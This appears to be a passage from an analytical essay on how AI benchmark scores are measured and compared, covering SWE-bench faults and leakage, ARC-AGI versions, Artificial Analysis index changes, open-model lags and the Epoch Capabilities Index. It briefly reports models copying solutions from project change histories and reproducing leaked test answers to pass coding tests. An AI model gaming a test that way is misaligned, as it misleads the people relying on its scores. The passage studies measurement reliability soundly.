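The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the audited tasks, which a strong model had struggled with, and faults are more common among such tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more faults.

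The second reason was leakage. The problem reports and their solutions are on the public internet, where developers gather training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their original solutions, sometimes word for word. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the test had been in a model's training data.

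OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An outside audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete repair passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

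### Ceilings that leak

If 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are impossible, a perfect programmer scores 83.6%. Near that limit, a trend line flattens even if models keep improving. But models can score above it if they have seen leaked solutions, so the flat part of the curve could understate or overstate progress.

Over the last six months of SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. If no model passed any of the 82 faulty tasks, the share of sound tasks solved rose from 89.6% to 96.8%. Failures on those tasks would then have fallen by more than two thirds, and the apparent slowdown would not mean that progress had slowed.

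Now suppose that the later model had memorized some of the solutions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. If the later model passed 31 faulty tasks and the earlier one passed none, the later model solved only 89.4% of the sound tasks and made no progress on them. The six-point gain fits both explanations, so we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

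In two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI classed about 23% and 25% of the tasks as broken, not counting those whose main fault was weak tests. If the broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 77%, but the best one scored 80.3%. It must have passed some of them by remembering the solution, finding it, or guessing what the tests required.

Leaks can also change which model comes first. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared four base models on 20 benchmark entries, then gave each model zero credit for the items that had leaked to it. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. This correction is too harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. Still, two of the other models lost less than two points.

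### What carries over from one version to the next

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark's aim as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, a moving target that requires new versions as models improve. ARC-AGI's designers do not present these versions as one continuous series. On this view, the reset is intentional, because a new test shows what models still cannot do, while an old test on which every model scores 98% no longer does. When GPT-6 Astra beat the third version, ARC Prize called it a milestone but not proof of general intelligence, and began considering what the next test should measure.

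If benchmark makers choose each new test for what models cannot yet do, scores will start near zero whether AI is improving quickly or slowly. A low launch score therefore needn't mean a setback for AI, but launch scores are also a poor measure of how fast it is improving.

Rankings are easier to carry over than scores, provided that the same models took both tests and that both tests can distinguish between them. The first results on ARC-AGI-2 didn't meet the second condition. On the first version, o3 scored 53% and the smaller o3-mini scored 34.5%, but both scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation generally treats scores below 5% on that test as noise, so the tie gives no information about how the two models rank.

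Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 agree only roughly. In the foundation's results from July to November 2026, every model below 80% on ARC-AGI-2 scored about 10% or less on ARC-AGI-3, and every model above 93% scored at least 96%. The six models between 82% and 92.5% scored anywhere from 3% to 97% on ARC-AGI-3, with little relation to their ARC-AGI-2 scores. This is too much scatter to fit a link like the one between MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

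Some of the scatter comes from the test procedure. GPT-5.6 beat Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 but lost badly on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI replied that its model scored higher with a newer programming interface and two additional settings. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that are available to all customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, but conceded that they create a parity problem between developers.

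Time to saturation, counted from a test's release, is the other quantity that needs no link. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, until the o3 preview. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 16 months, if GPT-5.6's 92.5% counts as saturation, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months. These three durations are weak evidence that progress has sped up, though it may well have.

Counting from a benchmark's publication includes the time before models come within reach of it. That period made up most of ARC-AGI-1's history, but once scores began to move in 2024, they rose from about 34% to 88% in less than a year. ARC-AGI-2 took longer, about 14 months, to go from 3% to 92.5%. Measured from when scores began to rise, only ARC-AGI-3 stands out, and it is the version with squared scores and a change of software along the way.

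The end of the period can shift just as easily. The o3 preview's 88% depended on a huge inference budget, and a version of o3 that OpenAI later released publicly scored 53%. Developers can also bring the end forward by preparing for a test's format. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened to the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the numbers that ARC puzzles assign to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbers nor the test's name.

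When a test has many faulty items, it's unclear what score would count as saturation. Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed at about 81%, which may have been close to the highest score an honest solver could get.

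## Artificial Analysis: an index that changed its tests as new models arrived

A score averaged over many tests depends less on any one of them, so faulty questions like those in SWE-bench Verified distort it less. The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis is such an average. But its component tests still saturate, and the company has to replace them. No test in the January 2026 version remained unchanged in the October version.

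### A weighted average

The index multiplies each test score *s* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

$$\text{index} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version of the index, which groups nine tests into four categories worth 25% each. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 46% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test with a weight of 15%. That adds 0.15 × 46 = 6.9 points to its index score.

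One test, AA-Briefcase, has no natural percentage score. It simulates business projects lasting several weeks and rates models on an Elo scale, as in chess. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. The test has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points becomes a lead of 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled that. The company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. Raschka, a researcher who tracks open models, notes that the published rating can change afterwards, so the published components may not add up to the official total.

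Apart from the weights, an average counts a point on one test the same as a point on another. Suppose model A scores 50% on one test and 90% on a second, while model B scores 60% and 82%. With equal weights, B leads by 71 to 70. Averaging log-odds instead puts A ahead by 1.10 to 0.96, because the same percentage-point gain raises log-odds more near the top of a test than near the middle. Rescaling the tests before averaging can therefore reverse the ranking, although rescaling the finished index would not.

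### Five versions in ten months

The table shows the main versions of 2026. "Private" means that developers cannot see the test questions or the answers.

| Version | Added | Dropped | Weight of private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (knowledge), CritPt (physics research) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench (programming), AIME 2025 (mathematics) | |
| 4.1 (June) | Harder versions of three tests | IFBench (following instructions) | about 20% |
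| 4.2 (4 September) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf (long documents) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 40% |
| 4.3 (September) | AutomationBench-AA (business software), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command-line terminal) | The tests that these two replaced | 45% |
| 5.0 (27 October) | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long texts) | 60% |

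The first of these changes cut the top score from 73 to 50. According to VentureBeat, the change was meant to leave room for further improvement. By June the top score had risen to 60.

Artificial Analysis said it dropped IFBench and GPQA Diamond because they were saturated. In v4.1, it also raised the weight of agent tests, in which models work through many steps with tools, from 25% to 34% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), then lowered it to 30% in v4.2. The share of private data has grown, which is meant to stop developers from preparing for the test.

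Smaller updates also changed how the company graded answers. In August it switched to a new grading model for three tests, and in November it regraded every model on CritPt. Counting these updates, the company used nine versions of the index in 2026.

In v5 the company also removed easy questions from a test it kept. The second edition of CritPt has 70 problems, and seven frontier models had solved 30 of them in all five attempts. The index uses only the other 40, the "hard subset", on which Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 72% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61% for Opus 5.5. If both models could also solve the 30 easy problems every time, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. Dropping questions that both models always solve multiplies the gap between them by 70/40, or 1.75. Because the filter removed problems that several models had all solved, rather than keeping problems that one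 model had failed, it should distort rankings less than some of the filters used for other tests.

### One week in September

GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September 2026. Their reported scores fell twice within about a week, although neither model had changed.

| Model | v4.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 55 | 53 |
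| Fable's lead | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The company's announcements match the later part of this sequence. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable first and Astra second when it introduced v4.2, and its v4.3 announcement gives both models a score of 53.

Astra's apparent gain over OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, also grew as the index changed. On 3 September, the day before v4.2, Artificial Analysis described the two models' performance on the index as similar. Astra led by four points under v4.2 and by six under v4.3, at 53 to 47.

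The new tests and weights explain some of the shift between Astra and Fable. GDP.pdf entered in v4.2 with a weight of 10%. Astra scored 33.2% on it and Fable 26.2%, which gave Astra a 0.7-point advantage on the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 entered in v4.3 with the same weight and gave Astra another 0.7 points over Fable. Version 4.2 also cut the weight of GDPval-AA from 20% to 10%. This probably hurt Fable 5.1, because its predecessor, Fable 5, had led that test by a wide margin in June.

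An obvious objection is that the company changed the test after seeing the results. On 3 September it wrote that Astra's higher prices outweighed the savings from using less text. On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new summary, under the same title, in which Astra tied with Fable at about 40% of the cost.

Artificial Analysis had said with v4.2 that it had been working on v5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. But the frontier was now moving so fast, it said, that it wanted to update immediately. With v4.3, it added that each change was justified on its own merits.

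The details give little support to the idea that the company chose the tests to help OpenAI. The largest addition in v4.2 was AA-Briefcase, and Fable 5.1 and another Anthropic model took the top two places on it. But the company still decided when to change the tests, even if it had good reasons for changing them. It could have avoided this problem by fixing the date in advance, or by publishing scores on both the old and new versions for a few months.

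### Linking version 4.3 to version 5

Seven models have reported scores on both v4.3 and v5. The best-fitting straight line through them is

$$\text{v5} = -40.7 + 1.68 \times \text{v4.3}$$

A *residual* is the difference between a model's actual score and the score on the line.

| v4.3 | v5 | Predicted v5 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 (GPT-6 Astra) | 57 | 48.2 | +8.8 |
| 56 | 54 | 53.2 | +0.8 |
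| 53 | 50 | 48.2 | +1.8 |
| 56 | 50 | 53.2 | −3.2 |
| 55 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 46 | 51.6 | −5.6 |
| 45 | 32 | 34.8 | −2.8 |
| 39 | 25 | 24.7 | +0.3 |

The slope means that a ten-point gap on v4.3 becomes about 17 points on v5. However, the slope's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 2.50, so the data are compatible with no widening at all. The upward slope also depends entirely on the two weakest models. Without them, the slope is −0.8, which would mean that better models on v4.3 tend to do worse on v5. That is mostly noise, because the remaining five models lie within three points of each other on v4.3. The slope suggests that v5 separates strong models from weak ones more widely, but it can't be used to convert a small gap at the frontier from one version to the other.

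The residuals are a deeper problem than the uncertain slope. Astra scored two points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on v4.3 but 11 points above it on v5. A change of scale alone, linear or not, cannot reverse the order of two models, so v5 must give more weight to abilities in which Astra is relatively strong.

### Chain-linking

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they measure inflation. They track the price of a fixed basket of goods, but people stop buying some goods and start buying others. In *chain-linking*, the office prices both the old and the new basket in one period, rescales the new series to match the old one in that period, and uses the new basket's price changes from then on.

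For an AI index, a model with scores on both versions can serve as the overlap:

$$\text{linked score} = \text{new score} \times \frac{\text{overlap model's old score}}{\text{overlap model's new score}}$$

Opus 5.5 led v5 at its launch with 58 points. Astra scored 61 on v4.1 and 57 on v5, so linking the two versions through Astra gives Opus 5.5 a score of 62 on the v4.1 scale. Using Fable 5.1 to link v4.1 to v4.3, and Astra only to link v4.3 to v5, gives Opus 5.5 a score of 67. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on v4.1, so Opus 5.5 is four points below it by the first method and one point above it by the second.

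Chain-linking works better for prices because they form a ratio scale. The Intelligence Index has no true zero, and a score of zero on one version need not match zero on the next, but a ratio link assumes that it does. The seven models average 51.0 on v4.3 and 44.9 on v5, so a ratio link based on those averages would shrink the gaps between models by 12%, while the fitted line stretches them by 68%. Small errors in each link also carry over to every later score, and there were four links between January and October.

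A stable ranking can understate how much the choice of tests matters, including in economics. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for AI services. The index fell by 0.10 log points a year (about 10%) when Zhu followed each model's price separately, as statistical agencies do for software, and by 0.73 log points a year (about 52%) after adjusting for quality, which Zhu estimated from benchmark scores.

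Zhu then removed benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But the spacing between models did change, which moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, enough to change the yearly price ratio by a factor of 1.6. A leaderboard whose ranking stays stable when its tests change may therefore still be a poor basis for measuring rates.

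Linking two versions of the index also requires scores for older models on the new version. Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of AI progress, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November 2026. Only the newest models had been re-scored on v5, so Globaia's chart could no longer show progress since 2023.

### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched a second index with v5, the Progress Index v1, which is meant to put models released years apart on one scale. The company's *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability across the company's tests, made with *item response theory*. This family of statistical models estimates test takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that teachers have long used it to compare students who took different exams.

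In its usual form, the expected score rises with capability along an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

Here θ is the model's capability and *d* is the test's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The *discrimination*, *a*, sets how steeply the score rises with capability.

Suppose a 2024 model scores 50% on an old test and a 2025 model scores 88%. The 2025 model scores 12% on a new test, and a 2026 model scores 50%. If both tests have a discrimination of 1, the 2025 model is two units above the 2024 model, and the 2026 model is two units above that. The 2024 and 2026 models are then four units apart, although they never took the same test. If the new test has a discrimination of 2, its scores rise twice as steeply, so the 2026 model is only one unit above the 2025 model. One shared model is not enough to determine which discrimination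 is right, so the method needs many models with overlapping tests.

This approach has advantages over the Intelligence Index. Results from retired tests can still help place old models, and replacing a test does not by itself reset the scale. The statistical fit also replaces much of the hand-picked weighting, although the company still decides which tests to run.

The single capability score is a strong simplification that works well if models that do better on one test generally do better on the others. Astra's residual of 8.8 points in the link to v5 suggests that the mix of tests still matters. The company's short description omits error margins, the form of the curve, and whether new results can change the scores of old models. The company says the chart uses each model's highest-scoring effort setting, so part of a rise may come from larger inference budgets.

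### Open-weight models: 3, 12 or 26 points behind

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a good test of these scales, because people often quote it as one number. In its v5 announcement, Artificial Analysis reported that the gap had widened from 3 points to 12. It counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model, at 46 against 58 for Opus 5.5, but Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights. The best models with released weights scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

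If the slope of 1.68 is right, stretching turns a three-point gap into a five-point gap. Most of the remaining seven points come from Kimi scoring 5.6 points below the fitted line. Two new tests account for much of this shortfall.

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |

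HLE-Diamond is a revised selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Together the two tests make up a quarter of the index's weight but account for more than half of the 12-point gap. If the index left them out and scaled up the other weights, the gap would be about seven points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi beat every closed model.

The 12-point gap isn't necessarily an error, because the new tests may have exposed weaknesses that the old ones missed. Both new tests are public, so the growing share of private data can't directly explain their large gaps. But the increase from 3 to 12 points measures a change in the index, so it would be wrong to conclude that open models suddenly fell behind in October.

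The gap is 12 or 26 points depending only on which models count as open. Moonshot released Kimi's weights in early November, about a week after v5 launched. The gap to the same closed model then fell from 26 points to 12 without any improvement in AI.

A user's hardware can matter as much. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings* reports on a study by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, with data up to 1 September. The best open model was three points behind the closed leader but needed dozens of specialized chips to run. The best open model that fitted on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fitted on a single graphics processor was 23 behind.

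SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, avoids version changes by setting the best score in each period to 100. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Meta's Llama-2-70B averaged 39.9. The scaling makes gaps from different periods look comparable, but the best models stay near 100 however much they improve, so it can't measure progress at the frontier.

### Measuring the gap in months

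Many analysts instead express the gap as a delay, by looking up when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Dborin, in *Prediction*, measures the gap this way, and so does Raschka.

In symbols, let *F*(*t*) be the best score of any closed model up to date *t*. If an open model with score *s* comes out at date *T*, its lag is

$$L = T - (\text{first date on which } F(t) \geq s)$$

If we replace every score *x* with *g*(*x*), where *g* is any function that always rises, such as the logarithm or the square of a positive score, then *g*(*F*(*t*)) is at least *g*(*s*) exactly when *F*(*t*) is at least *s*. The first date and the lag therefore stay the same. Calculating the lag requires only dates and an ordinal scale.

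*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a nearly straight capability index and an exponential curve of task lengths are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. If so, the two charts should differ on whether progress is accelerating but show the same lags. The lags should match only when they are read from actual records, because fitting straight lines to the scores first requires choosing a scale, and that choice can change the lag.

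Raschka's calculation for December 2026 uses a fixed copy of the Progress Index v1, so later revisions cannot change it. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary, gives the results. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The 64-day figure measures how long Moonshot took to catch up, while the 93-day figure measures the age, on 3 December, of the closed model that the best available open model could match.

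Other open models had longer lags at release: 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Dborin had predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that date the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points above Kimi.

Estimates by the research group Epoch AI and others differ by more than these choices of date would suggest.

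| Estimate | Tests used | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index v1 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average | Epoch's own capability index | 3 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

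Epoch AI equates its average lag of three months to about seven points on its index. The lag of six to seven months in its October report applies only to cybersecurity, so it doesn't contradict Raschka's estimate of three months for general capability. Mozilla's figure comes from fitted trends in which open models improve faster than closed ones, so it also depends on the date chosen for measuring the lag.

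*How far behind are open models?* found the largest difference, a lag about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. Open models may have been trained more on public questions or formats, which would make their public scores misleading. The private benchmarks may also test different abilities. The v5 results fit the second explanation a little better, since two public tests produced more than half of Kimi's gap. But both tests were new, so developers had had little time to prepare for them.

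Changing the version can also alter lags, because it can reorder the models. Fable 5.1 and Astra led v4.3 at its launch with 53 points each. Kimi beat both with 55, so its lag at release was less than two months on that version. On v5, however, Kimi had still not caught up with Astra.

When the frontier is flat, a small change in score can also cause a large change in the measured lag. Suppose the highest score by a closed model was 50 in January, rose to 51 in July and reached 60 in October. An open model released in December would be five months behind if it scored 51 and 11 months behind if it scored 50, so one point of noise would more than double the lag.

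The gap in capability between open and closed models can change even if the time lag stays the same. If open models always follow three months behind and closed models start improving twice as fast, users of open models will miss out on about twice as much improvement.

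## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining dozens of tests on one scale

Unlike a lag in months, a yearly rate of improvement requires an interval scale of capability. The best-documented attempt to build one from benchmark scores is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method, and Epoch AI maintains a public version. The ECI uses the same kind of statistical model as the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, but its equations and code are public, so critics can examine how much of the result comes from the scores and how much from the assumptions.

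### One equation for every model and test

The method applies the S-shaped curve of item response theory to whole benchmarks. For each model *m* and benchmark *b*, the predicted score is:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope, or discrimination. The *link function* σ, in this case the logistic curve, converts positions on the hidden scale into scores between 0 and 100%.

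Solving for capability gives *C*ₘ = *D*_b + (log-odds of the score)/α_b, so each score places a model a definite distance above or below a benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test. Model B scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on a hard one, and model C scores 50% on the hard test. Both tests have a slope of 1. A score of 88% has log-odds of about 2, so B is 2 units above A. A score of 27% has log-odds of about −1, so B is 1 unit below C. C is therefore 3 units above A, although they never took the same test. A tester could check the equation's predictions that A would score about 5% on the hard test and C about 95% on the easy one.

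The two tests may have different slopes, and a fourth model can help determine them. Suppose it scores 95% on the easy test, which puts it 1 unit above B. If the hard test also has a slope of 1, this model should score 50% on it. If it scores 73% instead, its log-odds on the hard test are 2 higher than B's, so the hard test is twice as steep as the easy one. C is then only half a unit above B.

Real scores contain noise, so they never fit perfectly. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjust them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates stable.

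Ho and colleagues' dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This covers about 19% of all possible model-benchmark pairs, or an average of seven benchmarks per model. They estimate 253 free parameters from these scores. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to connect the benchmarks. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own runs, which followed a consistent procedure. Others come from outside sources, which often used different software for different models.

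### Choosing a zero and a unit

The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. The predicted scores therefore stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double all of those values and halve every slope. Statisticians call this an *identifiability* problem. Different sets of values fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not help us choose between them.

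Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which they did by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. A different zero would change the percentage difference between these scores, so they don't show that GPT-5 is 66% more capable. Using another benchmark as the reference changed the estimates very little.

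The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit is about 24 public points. This rescaling doesn't affect comparisons between steps.

Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity. The new fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for things like lucky guesses. The two reference models have fixed values, and Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for every other model's position relative to them. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

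The fit uses all the data at once, so new results can change the scores of old models. One Epoch AI dataset lists OpenAI's o3 at about 144, and another lists it at 147, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5. That interval, which excludes the first dataset's value, covers uncertainty within one fit but not changes in the data or method between fits. Anyone comparing two ECI values should take both from the same edition.

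### The frontier trend

Among models that set a record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about 13 points a year on the public scale, or about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is four or five months of progress at this rate.

The fit uses no release dates or information about computing power, so it does not assume that capability rises steadily with time. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual tests. It depends more on the starting date. The main analysis begins in 2023, and including the sparser data from earlier years lowers the trend to 0.42 units a year,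 which would be consistent with a possible speed-up in 2024.

Developers might also raise their scores by training for well-known benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks for which leading developers had published results with benchmarks for which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equal to about two and a half months of frontier progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so this is weak evidence that developers trained for particular benchmarks. The comparison would also miss any such training that raised scores on both groups.

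Another check compares the index with *time horizons*, which measure how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with known time horizons. On the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data.

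According to the fitted line, one unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by 40. At a gain of 0.55 units a year, the time horizon doubles about every four months, although the paper's main text says five. The close fit is encouraging, but it does not show that the two measures capture the same ability, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything and so almost any two measures that rise over time will be correlated.

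### How well one number fits

The equation gives each model a single capability value, so it can't capture a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Its predictions have an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, a test that includes images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better.

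Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models score well on these tests at first, so most results lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where large differences in capability barely change the score.

Models with nearly the same ECI can have very different scores on a single test. These results are from Epoch AI and use a mathematics benchmark called OTIS Mock AIME:

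| Model | ECI | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning | 138.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, without extended reasoning | 138.6 | 40% |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 138.6 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 138.6 | 73% |

Some of this spread reflects the inference budget. With up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78% on the same test and had an ECI of 142.5. The larger budget added 4.4 points to its ECI, as much as the frontier gains in about four months. So part of a rise in the ECI may come from larger budgets, as with the Progress Index.

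Even so, most benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks that had enough models in common and found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI was 0.90, partly because each benchmark contributes to the index. Tests from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, agreed slightly less than tests from different categories (0.68 against 0.79). This difference is weak evidence because it comes from only 15 tests sorted by hand, but Desai and colleagues also found that tests of the same ability often agree no better than others.

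Burnham, also at Epoch AI, looked for further dimensions using *principal component analysis*. This technique finds the combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first closely matched the ECI. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because models that scored high on it were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often were.

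Some other researchers have found one component, and others three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to changes in which models researchers tested. The number of components is therefore not a fixed property of AI. If developers begin to specialize, one number will describe the field less well, even if it described earlier models adequately.

When there is more than one dimension, the choice of benchmarks affects the result. Suppose a model's coding score implies an ECI of 146 and its mathematics score implies 140. If the two tests have similar slopes and noise, the combined estimate is about 143. If somebody then randomly splits the coding test in half and enters each half as a separate benchmark, the estimate rises to about 144, although the model has not answered any new questions.

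Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises because they treat each benchmark's average score as a single result. Using each question's result instead would remove the weakness, but many benchmarks do not publish that data. This approach would also give a test with thousands of questions far more influence than one with 50, unless the analyst added weights.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Each one keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates the models' capabilities using only the tests in that domain. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 would do as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

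Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in every domain index, so all the indices rise at about the same overall pace. They can therefore show that a family of models has become relatively better at mathematics, but not that AI as a whole has improved faster at mathematics than at coding. The cybersecurity index required a separate fit with 34 additional benchmarks because the general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests.

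### Where the intervals come from

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis makes the more basic objection that even if one number ranks models well, the distances between them come from the link function. Choosing the logistic curve makes going from 27% to 50% half as large a step as going from 50% to 88%, but the scores alone don't establish that ratio.

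The objection becomes clearer if each benchmark is allowed its own rising curve, *f*_b, so that a model's score is *f*_b(*C*). Take any increasing function *g* and replace every capability *C* with *g*(*C*). Then replace each benchmark's curve with

$$\tilde f_b(x) = f_b\big(g^{-1}(x)\big)$$

The new curve undoes *g* before calculating the score, so every predicted score stays the same. Steady progress becomes exponential if *g* is the exponential function and slows down if *g* is the logarithm. We could not tell from any set of benchmark scores which version is right, and only the order of the models would be certain.

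The ECI avoids this by assuming that all the curves are logistic and differ only in position and steepness. Bending the capability scale would give them another shape, which the assumption rules out. Lewis doubts this assumption, which implies, for example, that on any benchmark, going from 22% to 37% takes about the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%.

Ho and colleagues also tested a *clipped-linear* link function, in which scores rise in a straight line from 0 to 100% and are flat beyond those points. It fitted about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, so there was little reason to prefer either.

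The choice can still matter. Suppose there are four successive models. The first scores 50% on an old test. The second and third take both that test and a new, harder one, scoring 88% and 97% on the old test and 12% and 27% on the new one. The fourth scores 73% on the new test. The early step is the gain from the first model to the second on the old test, from 50% to 88%. The late step is the gain from the third model to the fourth on the new test, from 27% to 73%.

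With logistic curves, the two shared models are 1.48 apart in log-odds on the old test and 1.00 apart on the new one, so the new test is 0.67 times as steep as the old one. The late step is 1.99 in log-odds on the new test, which equals 2.96 on the old test's scale. The table repeats the calculation with two other links.

| Link function | Slope of new test (old test = 1) | Early step | Late step | Late step ÷ early step |
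|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.67 | 1.99 | 2.96 | 1.48 |
| Bell curve (probit) | 0.80 | 1.17 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| Straight line | 1.67 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The late step is about 50% larger than the early one with the logistic link, but about 25% smaller with the straight line. The results differ because the shared models, like many flagship anchors, score near the top of the old test and near the bottom of the new one, and the two curves differ most at those extremes.

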